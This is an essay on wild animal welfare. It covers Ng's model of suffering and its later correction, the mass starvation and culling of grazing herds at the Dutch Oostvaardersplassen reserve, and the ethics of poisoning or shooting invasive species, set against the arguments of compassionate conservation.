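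*The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, an essay replying to Tomasik, argues that nobody can show whether the balance of happiness and suffering in the wild is positive or negative, because nobody can say how many unhappy ants outweigh one happy lion. This difficulty applies to any total for the whole of nature. It is less of a problem within a single species, where the comparison is between the feelings of young and adults.

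### Ng's model and the mistake in it

Ng, a welfare economist, tried to avoid these guesses by asking what feelings natural selection would produce. His paper proposed welfare biology, the study of how well or badly wild animals' lives go, and why. He found it hard to imagine that an animal that starves or gets eaten before it can mate has a good life. He then offered a model to support the stronger claim that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment.

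In the model, enjoyment rewards an animal that succeeds in surviving and mating, and suffering punishes one that fails. The gap between the two motivates the animal. Both feelings use up resources such as energy, and each extra unit of feeling uses more than the last. Creating the gap with some pleasure and some pain therefore takes fewer resources than creating it with twice as much pleasure and no pain, which is Ng's explanation of why suffering exists.

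Let *f*(*c*) be the amount of feeling, good or bad, that an amount *c* of resources produces. Ng assumes that *f* is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, and that it is the same for enjoyment and suffering. A species spends *x* on the enjoyment of each success and *y* on the suffering of each failure, with *k* failures for every success. Natural selection makes the gap *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) as large as possible for a given total cost *x* + *ky*. At the best split,

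*k f*′(*x*) = *f*′(*y*)

where *f*′ is the extra feeling that a little more spending would produce. If 1,000 animals fail for each one that succeeds, then the last bit of spending on suffering has to produce 1,000 times as much feeling as the last bit on enjoyment, because the cost recurs with every failure. So *y* is smaller than *x*, and each failure hurts less than each success pleases. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species.

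Ng still thought that the number of failures would always outweigh their mildness, so that *k f*(*y*) > *f*(*x*). In the argument from reproduction, this means that natural selection would always keep *h*/*s* below the threshold. He read this off a graph and named it the Buddhist Premise.

Twenty-four years later, Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, showed that it does not follow. At the best split *k* equals *f*′(*y*)/*f*′(*x*), and putting this into Ng's inequality gives

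*f*(*y*)*f*′(*y*) > *f*(*x*)*f*′(*x*)

Each side of the inequality is half the slope of the square of *f*. Since *y* is smaller than *x*, the inequality must hold if the square of *f* is also concave, but a concave *f* alone does not guarantee it.

Groff and Ng's counterexample is *f*(*c*) = *c*^(3/4), which is concave although its square is not. With *k* failures per success, the enjoyment of one success is *k*³ times the suffering of one failure. Ten failures per success therefore give 1,000 units of enjoyment and 10 of suffering. At the same ratio, the two totals are equal if *f* is the square root of *c*, and suffering is nearly five times as large as enjoyment if *f* is the fourth root. All three curves satisfy Ng's original assumptions, and nobody knows which is closest to the truth.

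Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, *f*(*c*) = ln(α*c* + 1), because people's perception of differences in length and other stimuli is roughly logarithmic. When failures vastly outnumber successes, the excess of suffering per animal approaches ln((α*M* + 1)/2), where *M* is the average budget for feelings per animal and α measures how readily resources turn into feeling. Suffering therefore outweighs happiness when α*M* is above 1. Below 1, the formula requires a negative amount of resources for suffering, so the sensible reading is that the animals that fail don't suffer. If a bigger budget means more intense experience, then on this curve the animals that feel most are the most likely to have more suffering than happiness overall.

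The correction removes a proof that suffering outweighs happiness in the wild, but it does not establish that happiness outweighs suffering. Groff, who now uses the surname Freitas-Groff, says so in *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019). Gloor quotes him as saying that this sort of argument is very speculative and deserves relatively little weight. He also thinks that the mistake may have influenced many people who had never read the proof, because later writers cited Ng, or cited others who relied on him. Horta is one of these writers, although his argument from reproduction does not need the model. Groff and Ng recommend agnosticism, more research, and conventional views on conservation until researchers know more.

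Some readers have since concluded from the corrected paper that where early death is nearly certain, natural selection will have made it nearly painless. Gloor finds this plausible for adult mayflies, which live a day or two and gain little from protecting an injured leg, but not for sea turtles. Most turtle hatchlings die, but those that survive may live another 50 to 80 years and need to protect their limbs throughout. Because only survivors breed, there is little selection pressure to reduce hatchlings' pain. The idea is more credible for cod larvae, whose brains still have much developing to do and which might lose little by developing the capacity for pain late.

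The model also ties enjoyment to success and suffering to failure, but a fish may eat well for a month before a predator eats it. *Most animals have bad lives* (2025) argues that such simplified models reveal very little. On that view, we should judge the life of a baby animal that starves after a week by thinking about that week. This seems right, but we would still need to find out what the week was like for the animal.

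### Measuring welfare in the wild

Very few people have tried. Veit and Browning (2026), in *Extending Animal Welfare Science to Include Wild Animals*, write that Ng's questions about which animals are sentient, whether their lives are good and how to improve them have received almost no attention from scientists. Wild Animal Initiative's *The scope of wild animal welfare science* likewise describes a relatively new discipline and lists the research it still needs. (Wild Animal Initiative is a nonprofit that funds and carries out such research.)

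Welfare scientists have at least become clearer about what they want to measure. Conservationists traditionally judged a wild animal's welfare by whether it could behave naturally, but Sandler and Palmer point out that natural behaviour includes potentially fatal fights between males. Many zoos now use the Five Domains framework. Assessors look at an animal's nutrition, environment, health and behaviour to judge the fifth domain, its mental state, which determines its welfare.

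Researchers can adapt parts of this to the field by weighing animals, counting their parasites, measuring stress hormones in their droppings and scoring how they move and behave. These measures are all indirect. Animals can have high levels of stress hormones when they mate as well as when they are afraid, and an experiment that lets an animal choose between two options shows which it prefers but not whether either makes its life good.

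Wildlife managers rarely collect even this much information for the animals' own sake. In Wild Animal Initiative's *Integrating welfare into coyote research and management*, published in April 2026, Shannon Ray writes that those who cull coyotes and those who want to live alongside them both usually judge success by population size, ecosystem health and the number of conflicts with people. But a stable population could still consist mostly of ill or hungry coyotes. Chris Nagy, who studies coyotes in New York City, tells people to tolerate the animals out of respect for other living things, since two coyotes in Central Park will make no difference to the rats. Catalina's foxes, with their yearly weighing and parasite treatment, are unusual in being checked as individuals, and even their records do not show whether a fox enjoys its life.

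To work out whether suffering outweighs happiness in even one species, researchers would have to follow newborns as well as adults. An animal that lives long enough to be caught and weighed is already lucky, so studying adults reveals little about *s*. Researchers would also need a zero point, below which an experience counts as bad, and a way to compare a minute of agony with a month of mild contentment. Better instruments will not fully settle that comparison, because people disagree about how much contentment could make up for agony, even in their own lives.

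Browning and Veit admit that, until better methods exist, they and their opponents are relying on intuition. This is a strong reason to doubt anyone who is sure that a forest's animals would be better off never having existed, or that their happiness justifies keeping the forest as it is. The uncertainty doesn't count against vaccinating animals, because disease makes an animal worse off whether or not suffering outweighs happiness overall.

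## Letting natural processes run: the Oostvaardersplassen

Most conservationists decide what a place should contain, such as a certain orchid or forty pairs of bitterns, and manage it accordingly. Supporters of process-based rewilding instead try to restore grazing, flooding, competition and natural death, and accept whatever landscape and mix of species follows. This suits an ecocentrist who values natural processes more than any particular set of species. It can also leave many animals hungry, because food limits the size of a herd when nothing else does.

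Dutch managers tried letting natural processes run for about two decades at the Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced reserve of roughly 5,500 hectares between Almere and Lelystad. They recorded how many of its large animals died each winter and why, and few wild herds have such records.

### Cattle, horses and deer on a new polder

The reserve lay under water until engineers drained the surrounding polder in 1968. Planners had meant the land for industry or farming. It was too low and wet for either, according to Omroep Flevoland's *Oostvaardersplassen is 40 jaar 'Staatsnatuurmonument', gaf ruim baan aan de natuurontwikkeling*, and it turned into a marsh full of birds. Greylag geese stopped reeds from choking the marsh, and they needed short grass nearby. To provide it, managers released 32 Heck cattle in 1983, 20 konik horses in 1984 and 42 red deer in 1992. (Heck cattle are a German breed meant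 to resemble the extinct aurochs, and koniks are hardy Polish ponies.)

The Dutch ecologist Frans Vera, who helped to shape the reserve, argued in *Grazing Ecology and Forest History* (2000) that large grazers like these maintained prehistoric lowland Europe as a shifting mosaic of grass, scrub and groves. In his theory, thorny shrubs such as blackthorn spread into grassland because grazers avoid them. Young oaks grow up protected by the thorns and eventually shade out the shrubs. Grazers then enter the grove and eat every seedling, so grass returns when the old trees die. Vera's main evidence was that oak and hazel pollen is common in prehistoric sediments, although both trees regenerate poorly in deep shade. The ecologist Fraser Mitchell replied in 2005 that both were also common in prehistoric Ireland, which had hardly any large grazers.

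If Vera was right, cattle and horses living at natural densities should produce a half-open landscape by themselves, so nobody was supposed to set their numbers. In 1996, Staatsbosbeheer, the Dutch state forestry service, took over the reserve, and the agriculture minister classified the animals as wild, a decision the courts later upheld. A fence kept the animals in, and no large predators lived inside it.

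A government-appointed commission of scientists and vets later described how such a herd grows. ICMO2's *Natural processes, animal welfare, moral aspects and management of the Oostvaardersplassen* (2010) uses a standard formula:

*N*ₜ₊₁ = *N*ₜ *e*^(*r*(1 − *N*ₜ/*K*))

Here *N*ₜ is the number of animals in year *t*, *r* is the herd's growth rate when food is plentiful, and *K* is the carrying capacity, the number at which growth stops. As food runs short, females have fewer young and more animals die, until deaths match births. ICMO2 put *K* at about 3,500 animals over a year old.

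Under the formula, a herd larger than *K* shrinks gradually. One that can grow by 30% a year would shrink by only about 12% in a year if it were 50% larger than *K*. But *K* is much lower in winter than in summer, and lower still in a late frost, so herds can build up over several mild years and then crash.

ICMO2 adds that people use "carrying capacity" in two other senses. One is the number of animals that keeps the landscape in a desired state, such as one with shrubs and voles. The other is the number at which the public will tolerate the animals' condition. ICMO2 thinks many of the reserve's troubles arose because both numbers may be lower than the number the land can feed.

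### Shooting animals before they starve

After many animals died in the winter of 2005, the government appointed a first commission, ICMO1. In 2006 it advised rangers to shoot animals in poor condition that had no foreseeable chance of surviving. The aim was to shoot 90% of them while they could still stand, but in the worst periods the rangers managed 75 to 80%. Television pictures of starving animals in 2010 led to a second commission, ICMO2, which recommended shooting them earlier.

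Under the early-shooting rule, rangers consider an animal's prospects as well as its condition. They would leave a very thin deer alone if the weather was good and the grass was growing, but shoot an equally thin one in a long frost with little left to eat. They would spare a well-fed deer in the same frost.

The early-shooting rule is a bigger concession to animal welfare than the 2006 rule, which only shortened deaths that were already almost certain. ICMO2 accepts that rangers will now kill some animals that would have lived, so the rangers' forecasts partly replace natural selection. It also says that managers have a moral duty to minimise unnecessary suffering, whether the animals are wild or kept. Someone who values starvation as a natural process has no obvious reason to spare animals its last few weeks, so supporters of the early-shooting rule have already accepted that suffering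 matters.

Even so, an animal has to go hungry before it qualifies, and the rule does nothing to keep the next generation small. ICMO2 defined welfare as the ability to respond to hunger, cold and injury, rather than freedom from them. But a hungry deer's most useful response is often to walk to where there is more food, and the fence prevents that.

### The winter of 2017–18

Two mild winters had let the herds grow, and in autumn 2017 helicopter crews counted about 5,230 animals, or 2.8 per hectare of grassland. That winter was slightly warmer than average, but it began wet and turned cold in February, when the animals had already used up much of their fat. They grazed parts of the grassland bare and stripped bark from the trees. Cornelissen, Beemster and Kuypers (2018) give the number of deaths between December and April in Staatsbosbeheer's monitoring report, *Vegetatie, vogels, grote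 herbivoren en recreatie in de Oostvaardersplassen*.

| | Counted in autumn 2017 | Dead by 30 April 2018 | Share of the count | Left, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red deer | 3,950 | 2,684 | 68% | 1,266 |
| Konik horses | 1,050 | 467 | 44% | 583 |
| Heck cattle | 230 | 75 | 33% | 155 |
| Total | 5,230 | 3,226 | 62% | 2,004 |

Rangers shot 89% of the animals that died, judging them unlikely to survive. The other 350 or so died without being shot. Hunger led to nearly all of these deaths, including most of the shootings, since poor condition accounts for 96% of them.

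After protesters threw hay over the fence, the province of Flevoland ordered official feeding. Staff put out 600 tonnes of hay from 1 March to 3 May, and the cattle and horses ate it more readily than the deer. ICMO2 had advised against feeding eight years earlier. It argued that by the time managers decide to feed, many animals are already breaking down their own muscle and can't recover, and that rich food can kill deer and cattle whose stomachs have adapted to coarse winter forage. Feeding also leaves a larger herd to go hungry later, as it would on Catalina.

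In April 2018 a committee led by the former politician Pieter van Geel published its advice to the province. *Advies Beheer Oostvaardersplassen* (Externe Begeleidingscommissie beheer Oostvaardersplassen, 2018) gives 2,969 deaths and about 2,260 survivors up to the end of March. The table shows 2,004 survivors because another 257 animals died in April.

Both figures for survivors are probably much too low, judging by later culls and counts. Cornelissen, Beemster and Kuypers (2019), in the next edition of *Vegetatie, vogels, grote herbivoren en recreatie in de Oostvaardersplassen*, report that rangers shot 1,737 deer the following winter and that a helicopter count in October 2019 still found 1,525. A herd of 1,266 could not have produced these numbers, even if it had grown by half in each of the two summers. If the herd grew by 30% a year, as Van Geel's committee assumed, about 2,250 deer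 must have been alive in May 2018. The autumn count had therefore probably missed nearly a thousand deer, some of which may have been hidden in the marsh or the woods. In that case, about 54% of the deer died, rather than 68%.

### A cap on the herds

Van Geel's committee concluded that early shooting works in mild winters but also lets the herds grow until they crash. It based its cap on the mid-1990s, when few animals starved. There were then about 1.4 animals per hectare, and 10% died in a year. The committee also wanted to flood or plant part of the grassland, which would leave 1,080 hectares for grazing. Applying the mid-1990s density to that area gives a cap of about 1,500 animals. The committee wanted managers to cut the herds to 1,100 first so that the turf could recover.

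This ended the policy of letting the herds regulate their own numbers. The committee cited a 2017 appeal court ruling in describing the animals as "kept wild animals", a category that fits neither of the usual ideas about what people owe animals. It wanted managers to catch surplus horses and move them elsewhere, but saw no practical way to remove deer, including healthy ones, except by shooting them.

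The shooting began in December 2018. Volunteers at the visitor centre trained to handle aggression, and there were fewer guided tours on one side of the reserve, partly because of threatened demonstrations. Staatsbosbeheer also sent 151 horses to Belarus and 29 to Spain. In October 2019, the reserve still had 1,525 deer, 490 horses and 280 cattle. The total of 2,295 was about 50% above the cap and more than double the target of 1,100.

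The surviving animals were in much better condition. For that year, Staatsbosbeheer's 2019 monitoring report lists only 18 animals that rangers shot to prevent suffering and six that died naturally, none of them from hunger. The winter was mild, so the improvement wasn't due only to the smaller number of animals.

### Was it cruel?

Many of the protesters thought that leaving the herds to starve was plain cruelty. One can agree with them without believing that wild animals' lives are bad on balance. Suppose a deer lives for four years and starves for the last month. Each day of starvation would have to be about 48 times as bad as an ordinary day is good for the bad to outweigh the good, so one could reasonably think that these deer had lives worth living. But managers chose the larger herd, when a smaller one on the same land could have had the good years without the month of starvation.

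ICMO2 defended the reserve by comparing it with similar ecosystems. It judged the animals' welfare to be broadly similar, apart from a lack of shelter, and noted that grazing animals commonly die in late winter even where there are few of them. A sentientist can accept all of this and conclude that animals elsewhere need help too. The comparison better answers people who objected only because the starving animals were visible from the road.

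A stronger reply is that a cap also requires killing. If 10% of a capped herd dies each winter and the number of survivors grows by 30% in summer, managers have to remove about 250 healthy animals every year to keep the herd at 1,500. ICMO2 warned that well-fed females have more young, so the killing must continue indefinitely. Regan would object to this, as to other culls. But the cap looks clearly better to someone who judges policies by the suffering they cause, because it would take almost 13 years of such removals to kill as many animals as died in that one winter, and the remaining animals would seldom go hungry.

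The first policy was therefore hard to justify on welfare grounds. Its defenders needed to show that self-regulating herds were worth the additional hunger, and most would have cited the benefits to the ecosystem.

### A fair test?

Many ecologists reply that the managers never had a complete ecosystem to work with. Both ICMO commissions wanted a corridor to the Horsterwold, a forest in the same province, so that the animals could find shelter and other food in winter. In 2011 the national government decided not to build it, and much of the land has since gone back to farming. ICMO2 found that soil formation, plant competition and the recycling of nutrients ran naturally inside the reserve. But people had drawn its boundary, controlled its water, kept out predators and prevented migration.

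More space would have helped the animals in a cold week, but it would not have ended the hunger, as ICMO2 itself says, because the herds would have grown until food ran short again. Animals also starve in the Serengeti, a much larger and more complete ecosystem where the herds migrate and share the land with lions and hyenas. Simon Mduma and colleagues found in 1999 that undernutrition caused about three quarters of the wildebeest deaths they examined there.

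The claim that the test was unfair also has a practical problem, because almost any new reserve in a country as crowded as the Netherlands will have a fence, a road or a farm around it. The Oostvaardersplassen may be weak evidence about prehistoric Europe, but it is a reasonable guide to what happens when people put fast-breeding grazers on fertile land that the animals can't leave.

### The trees and the birds

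The policy's results were also poor by some ecological standards. Van Geel's committee says that managers always intended a half-open landscape, but the animals ate or trampled nearly all the shrubs, tall herbs and young trees, leaving a plain of short grass. Roe deer, hares, rabbits, voles and frogs became much scarcer or disappeared. Managers are planting trees behind fences, and the committee suggested protecting some with hawthorn and blackthorn. In Vera's theory, thorny shrubs protect young trees without human help. His supporters can answer that the shrubs need a few years of light grazing to get established, and that a herd limited only by food may rarely graze that lightly.

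By 2010, 17 of the 33 bird species that ICMO2 examined were declining in the reserve although they were stable or increasing elsewhere in the country. Most of the 17 depend on water or reeds rather than grassland, so ICMO2 blamed the management of water levels. It found no evidence that heavy grazing had harmed the protected species. Lapwings and golden plovers, which like short grass, increased.

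Van Geel's committee gave grazing more of the blame. Bare banks and the loss of voles and frogs meant less food for harriers and herons. Several people also told the committee that the huge area of short grass had encouraged geese to stay all year and eat the young reeds. Grazing on dry land could plausibly damage a marsh this way. Water levels clearly mattered too. Cornelissen and colleagues describe bitterns falling from nearly 50 breeding pairs in 2005 to a handful in 2014, when the water was low, and partly recovering once it rose. Marsh harriers increased from just over 40 pairs in 1999 to more than 60.

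Whether these losses count as failure depends on the ecocentric goal. European law protects the reserve for the sake of 31 bird species and sets target numbers for them, so by that standard the declines are serious. A strict supporter of natural processes needn't mind them. ICMO1 had advised managers to accept the disappearance of the Heck cattle if deer and horses outcompeted them. Van Geel's committee wanted the cattle protected and their numbers increased, and it complained that the law sets fixed targets for birds even though nature keeps changing.

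The strict position is consistent, but no result could count against it. Vera's theory, by contrast, made a prediction about trees, which has so far failed on this site. If a bare plain with few voles is just as good as a mosaic full of birds, an ecocentrist needs some other way to explain why the process justified letting several thousand animals go hungry.

### Would wolves have helped?

Wolves are the obvious missing part of the ecosystem. The experts Van Geel's committee consulted thought the reserve could hold only a few wolves or lynx, and that these would affect where the deer grazed more than how many deer there were. A European wolf pack usually ranges over at least 100 square kilometres, about twice the area of the whole reserve. If one pack had lived there anyway and killed a deer every day, it would have killed 365 a year. In the year before the crash, the deer herd grew by roughly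 500 even after deaths. The wolves would have slowed that growth without stopping it, and the deer would still have gone hungry a little later.

Enough wolves to hold the herds well below the food limit might shorten the animals' suffering. ICMO2 judged that animals in the reserve suffered for longer before death than animals in herds that predators regulate, even with rangers shooting the weak ones. Wolves might also reduce the number of deaths. In a made-up example, a hungry herd of 5,000 that has 20 young per 100 animals each year loses 1,000 a year once it stops growing, while a well-fed herd of 2,000 that has 30 per 100 loses 600. But the wolves would kill many calves, some deaths would be slow and bloody, and the wolves would go hungry too. On balance, a predator that controls a herd probably reduces the herd's suffering compared with starvation, so anyone who hopes to end predation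 would first need another way to limit its numbers.

A deer shot cleanly in autumn avoids both starvation and being chased by wolves, although ICMO2 thought regular hunting makes the surviving deer more fearful. If people are willing to shoot deer, the case for wolves depends mainly on the value of predation as a natural process, or on the recovery of plants where deer are afraid to graze, and much less on the welfare of the deer.

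## Killing animals to protect species

The rangers at the Oostvaardersplassen mostly shot animals that were already starving, but conservationists protecting native species from introduced ones have to kill healthy animals, sometimes every member of the introduced species in an area. Introduced species are species that people have carried outside their native range, on purpose or by accident. Conservationists call them invasive when they spread and harm native species, as rats do when they eat seabird chicks on islands that had no ground predators. Lethal control means killing animals to reduce or remove such a population.

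An ecocentrist who wants to keep every species has a strong reason to support killing animals that threaten other species. Islands make up about 5% of the world's land but account for 61% of extinctions since the 1500s, according to Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*. They consider invasive species the main cause of extinctions on islands.

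### Clearing an island

An eradication succeeds only if people kill every animal, kill them faster than they can breed, and keep others from arriving. Rat eradications nearly always use poison. On large islands, helicopters drop cereal pellets in overlapping strips so that no rat's home range is left without bait, and they often repeat the drop a few weeks later. Crews prefer a season when the rats are hungry and few native birds are around to eat the pellets.

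Spatz and colleagues count 1,550 eradication attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019, more than half of them against rats. They report a success rate of 88%, but this excludes 167 cases in which the animals later came back. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 78%. Mice are harder to remove than rats. On Gough Island in the South Atlantic, introduced mice gnaw albatross chicks to death. Crews dropped bait there in 2021, but a camera recorded a surviving mouse later that year.

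Native animals have clearly gained from successful eradications. In *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains* (2016), Jones, Holmes and colleagues counted 236 native species that had benefited on 181 islands and only seven that had been harmed. Four threatened species moved to a lower category of extinction risk. The true numbers of species helped and harmed are probably higher, because managers rarely monitor an island's wildlife after confirming that the invaders are gone (*Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories*). The model in *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* suggests that removing invasive mammals could prevent 41 to 75% of the future losses of threatened island populations, but would do little good on large, wet islands.

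### A whole country, and half a million owls

New Zealand wants to eradicate possums, stoats, ferrets, weasels and three species of rat from the whole country by 2050. It added feral cats to the list in March 2026 (Department of Conservation, *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand*, 2026). There may be more than 2.5 million of these cats, according to Kinship's *New Zealand Feral Cat Cull 2050*, although animal welfare groups dispute the figure.

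So far, most of the work is suppression, which means killing enough predators to give native species some relief and repeating this when the predators recover. It covers more than 1.8 million hectares of public conservation land. In Fiordland, 60% of the chicks of a kiwi called the tokoeka now survive, up from none. Possums are gone from more than 100,000 hectares of South Westland. The department is preparing to clear Auckland Island (46,000 hectares) and testing whether it could clear Stewart Island (186,000 hectares). In June 2026 the government promised $10 million over five years for the Auckland region, including its first predator elimination project in the mainland city (New Zealand Government, *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau*, 2026).

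The Department of Conservation's *Predator Free 2050 National Action Plan 2026–2030* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to eradicate the predators completely, and that only 20% of New Zealanders are confident it can be done. Some animals avoid every trap and bait, and finding the last few is slow and expensive. The department reports progress in hectares cleared and birds recovered, so it is hard to tell how many animals the programme kills.

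In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years to protect spotted owls in the Pacific states. Shooters lure the barred owls with recorded calls and use shotguns, which usually kill at once. David Wiens and colleagues reported in 2021 that spotted owl numbers held almost steady where shooters had removed barred owls, but fell by about 12% a year where they had not. Animal welfare groups have sued to stop the plan, and in October 2025 the US Senate rejected a resolution that would have blocked it.

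Barred owls spread west on their own, though settlers probably helped by planting trees on the plains, so people disagree about whether the owls are invasive. A sentientist would not give spotted owls more weight for being rare, just as she would not for Catalina's foxes. She would need to know how shooting barred owls affects owls and their prey overall.

### A week to die

Rats usually die much more slowly than owls. Brodifacoum, the standard poison for island eradications, prevents blood from clotting by blocking the recycling of vitamin K, and the animal eventually bleeds to death internally. Fisher, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Anticoagulant Rodenticides, Islands, and Animal Welfare Accountancy*, report that rats typically fall ill after three or four days and die six to nine days after first eating such bait. The delay is necessary because a rat that felt sick at once would stop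 eating before it had eaten a lethal dose. In one experiment with brodifacoum, a third of the rats became paralysed. Those that were partly paralysed lay conscious for an average of 11 hours before they died.

De Ruyver, Baert and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing animal welfare impact of fourteen control and dispatch methods*, asked eight experts to score ways of controlling rats and mice by the suffering they cause. Anticoagulants such as brodifacoum were among the worst, as was leaving trapped animals to die of thirst, hunger or cold. Traps that fire a bolt into the skull were among the best. The scores cover only the target animals, so they leave out birds that eat the bait or the dead rats. They also leave out pups in the nest, which may starve or die of thirst after their mother is poisoned.

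Poison accounts for 95% of successful rat eradications. A sentientist would ask why crews don't use the bolt traps instead. Traps would eradicate the rats only if every rat walked into one, which is hard to arrange on a remote mountain.

Fisher and colleagues still defend eradication on welfare grounds. People in towns and on farms poison rats every year without eliminating them, so the number of poisoned animals keeps growing, whereas an eradication kills the whole population once. This argument is good for inhabited islands where residents already use poison, but weaker for uninhabited islands, where the rats would otherwise be left alone. SPCA New Zealand, the country's main animal welfare charity, supports protecting native species but wants the government to fund less painful ways of killing.

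### What compassionate conservationists propose

The charity's position is close to the minimal form of compassionate conservation, under which conservationists should choose the effective method that causes the least suffering. Critics say good conservationists already do this. The strong form rules out all killing for conservation.

The movement's best-known statement is by Wallach, Bekoff and colleagues (2018), in *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation*. They set out four principles:

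- *First, do no harm*: doing nothing may be better than an intervention that risks more harm than good.
- *Individuals matter*: an animal has value of its own, apart from its role in a population.
- *Inclusivity*: this holds whether the animal is common or rare, native or introduced.
- *Peaceful coexistence*: when people and wildlife conflict, people should first look at changing what they do themselves.

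They defend these as expressions of compassion, which they regard as a virtue, so they ask what a compassionate person would do as well as what would produce the best result. They also object that conservationists who kill animals without checking whether it works are in a poor position to call the killing necessary. In Australia, 68% of conservation culls of medium-sized and large mammals involved no monitoring of either the animals being killed or the species the culls were meant to help.

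The alternatives to killing that Wallach and colleagues propose include guarding, predators and acceptance. On Middle Island, off the Australian state of Victoria, foxes had reduced a colony of little penguins to fewer than ten birds before managers brought in Maremma sheepdogs in 2006. The colony recovered to more than 100 birds. Guard dogs suit a small colony next to a town much better than a rat-infested island of 40,000 hectares. Wallach and colleagues also want people to stop killing dingoes, which suppress foxes and cats and so may protect smaller animals.

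Acceptance means valuing introduced species as part of ecosystems that are changing anyway. Wallach and colleagues argue that most introduced species have not caused extinctions, and that some species threatened in their native range find refuge elsewhere. Even if both points are true, they give no reason to tolerate mice on Gough Island, because one harmful species can wipe out a bird that lives nowhere else.

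### Do more animals die if nobody kills?

In *Deconstructing compassionate conservation* (2019), Hayward, Callen and colleagues argue that the movement fails by its own standard. If people refuse to harm foxes and cats in Australia, those predators will keep killing vast numbers of native animals, and species may disappear. Hayward and colleagues add that about 14,500 kangaroos starved in one Australian national park during the 1982–83 drought, when nobody was controlling their numbers.

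An imaginary island shows what this argument depends on. Suppose 10,000 rats live there and each kills one seabird chick a year on average. Managers can leave the rats alone. They can eradicate them once, with poison that also kills 500 native birds. Or they can poison 70% of the rats every year, which saves 70% of the chicks but kills 350 native birds each time. These are the deaths over 30 years:

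| | Leave the rats | Eradicate once | Poison every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals that people poison | 0 | 10,500 | 220,500 |
| Chicks that rats kill | 300,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Total | 300,000 | 10,500 | 310,500 |

Within just over a year, the eradication saves as many animals as it kills. The risk of failure hardly changes this, because if each attempt has an 88% chance of success and managers repeat it until it works, they will poison about 12,000 animals on average. Yearly poisoning, however, kills slightly more animals than it saves. It would save more than it kills only if each rat killed more than 1.05 chicks a year. A feral cat can kill several hundred animals a year, so the critics' argument is much stronger for cats than for these rats.

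But the table leaves out most of the deaths on the island. The chicks that rats don't kill will die later of something else, and many young seabirds starve at sea. The rats would also have died without poison, usually young. If 30,000 rats are born each year, about 900,000 will die in 30 years, and an eradication prevents those deaths only by preventing the births. Since every animal dies once, counting all deaths over a long period is nearly the same as counting births.

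Someone who cares about suffering would instead count how long it lasts. If each poisoned animal suffers for four days, the eradication causes 42,000 days of suffering. If a rat takes an hour to kill a chick, 300,000 chicks suffer for a total of 12,500 days, so the poison causes more suffering than it prevents. The totals are equal if each chick takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes to die. This assumes that an hour of either death is equally bad. The mice on Gough can take days to kill an albatross chick, so the comparison may strongly favour poison there.

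Other assumptions can reverse the result again. If the 900,000 rats would each have suffered for an hour as they died naturally, that adds 37,500 days to the harm of leaving them, which makes eradication the less harmful choice even if the chicks die quickly. If each saved chick later starves for a day, that adds 300,000 days to the harm of eradication, though the birds may have had good years first. An ecocentrist can ignore these calculations when the birds would otherwise go extinct, but a sentientist has to consider them and also decide whether a rat's life is worth living.

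### Contraception instead of poison

Sterilising the rats would avoid the week of bleeding. On the imaginary island, if the last rats died two years after they stopped breeding, they would kill at most 20,000 more chicks. More animals would die than if managers poisoned the rats, but far fewer than if they did nothing, and most animal advocates would probably accept that tradeoff.

No bait can yet do this across a whole island. Researchers have developed drugs that reduce rats' fertility, but every female would have to eat enough to become sterile. If a few didn't, their young would have more food and a better chance of surviving. By 2030, New Zealand wants to identify a workable control technique other than poisons and traps. It is exploring fertility control and genetic methods, which might include gene drives that spread infertility through wild rodents.

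The strong form of compassionate conservation may not allow even this. Hayward and colleagues warn that a ban on harm could extend to forced contraception, fences that restrict animals' movement, and relocation. Callen and colleagues (2020), in *Envisioning the future with compassionate conservation*, extend the warning to captive breeding. Compassionate conservationists can answer that they rule out only intentional and unnecessary harm, but then they need to explain why poisoning the mice on Gough is unnecessary.

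### Rats as persons, and people's responsibility

Wallach told the journalist Emma Marris, who had asked about Gough, that nobody had given people the right to decide which animals live and die there. Hayward and colleagues reply that coexistence is impossible once one of the species is extinct. They also find it inconsistent to oppose poison while encouraging dingoes to kill cats and foxes, since it makes no difference to a fox who kills it. They claim that professionals nearly always kill more humanely than predators, which is plausible when a good marksman does the killing but hard to believe when the method is the poison brodifacoum.

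In *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation*, Wallach, Batavia and colleagues (2020) reply that such objections rest on human exceptionalism, the view that humans have a moral status separate from and higher than that of all other species. They regard sentient animals as persons. Nobody would cull people to save a rare bird, however many lives the cull saved, so if a mouse is a person, it should not be culled for that purpose either.

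This reply is serious, but it doesn't settle the case. If mice are persons, then so are albatross chicks, and many people think killing an attacker to save a victim is permissible, even if the attacker isn't to blame. The harder problem for the eradicators is that poison kills every mouse, including those that have never attacked a chick.

Responsibility for harm can also count both for and against killing the mice. Under a strict rule against harming animals, dropping the bait is worse than letting the mice keep killing albatrosses. But sailors brought the mice to Gough, so people are partly responsible for the albatross deaths. Someone who takes duties not to harm seriously might therefore feel obliged to remedy that harm, much as a person who has released a dangerous dog should stop it.

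Some critics share the movement's aims and doubt only its first principle. In *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist*, an animal welfare researcher worries that a virtuous decision not to act could still have terrible results for the animals. *The Virtue of Compassion in Conservation* goes further, arguing that compassion itself may support a harmful policy in a tragic situation. Wallach and colleagues admit that some conflicts have no good solution, and say that compassionate people must then bear a sense of responsibility and powerlessness. Their answer gives the managers of Gough no way to choose between the mice and the birds.

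### No halfway house

Supporters of compassionate conservation have mostly accepted only a duty not to harm wild animals, so their position is less of a compromise between conservation and concern for wild animal suffering than it appears. They object to rangers poisoning rats, but they don't ask anyone to feed starving rats, and they promote dingoes even though dingoes will kill foxes.

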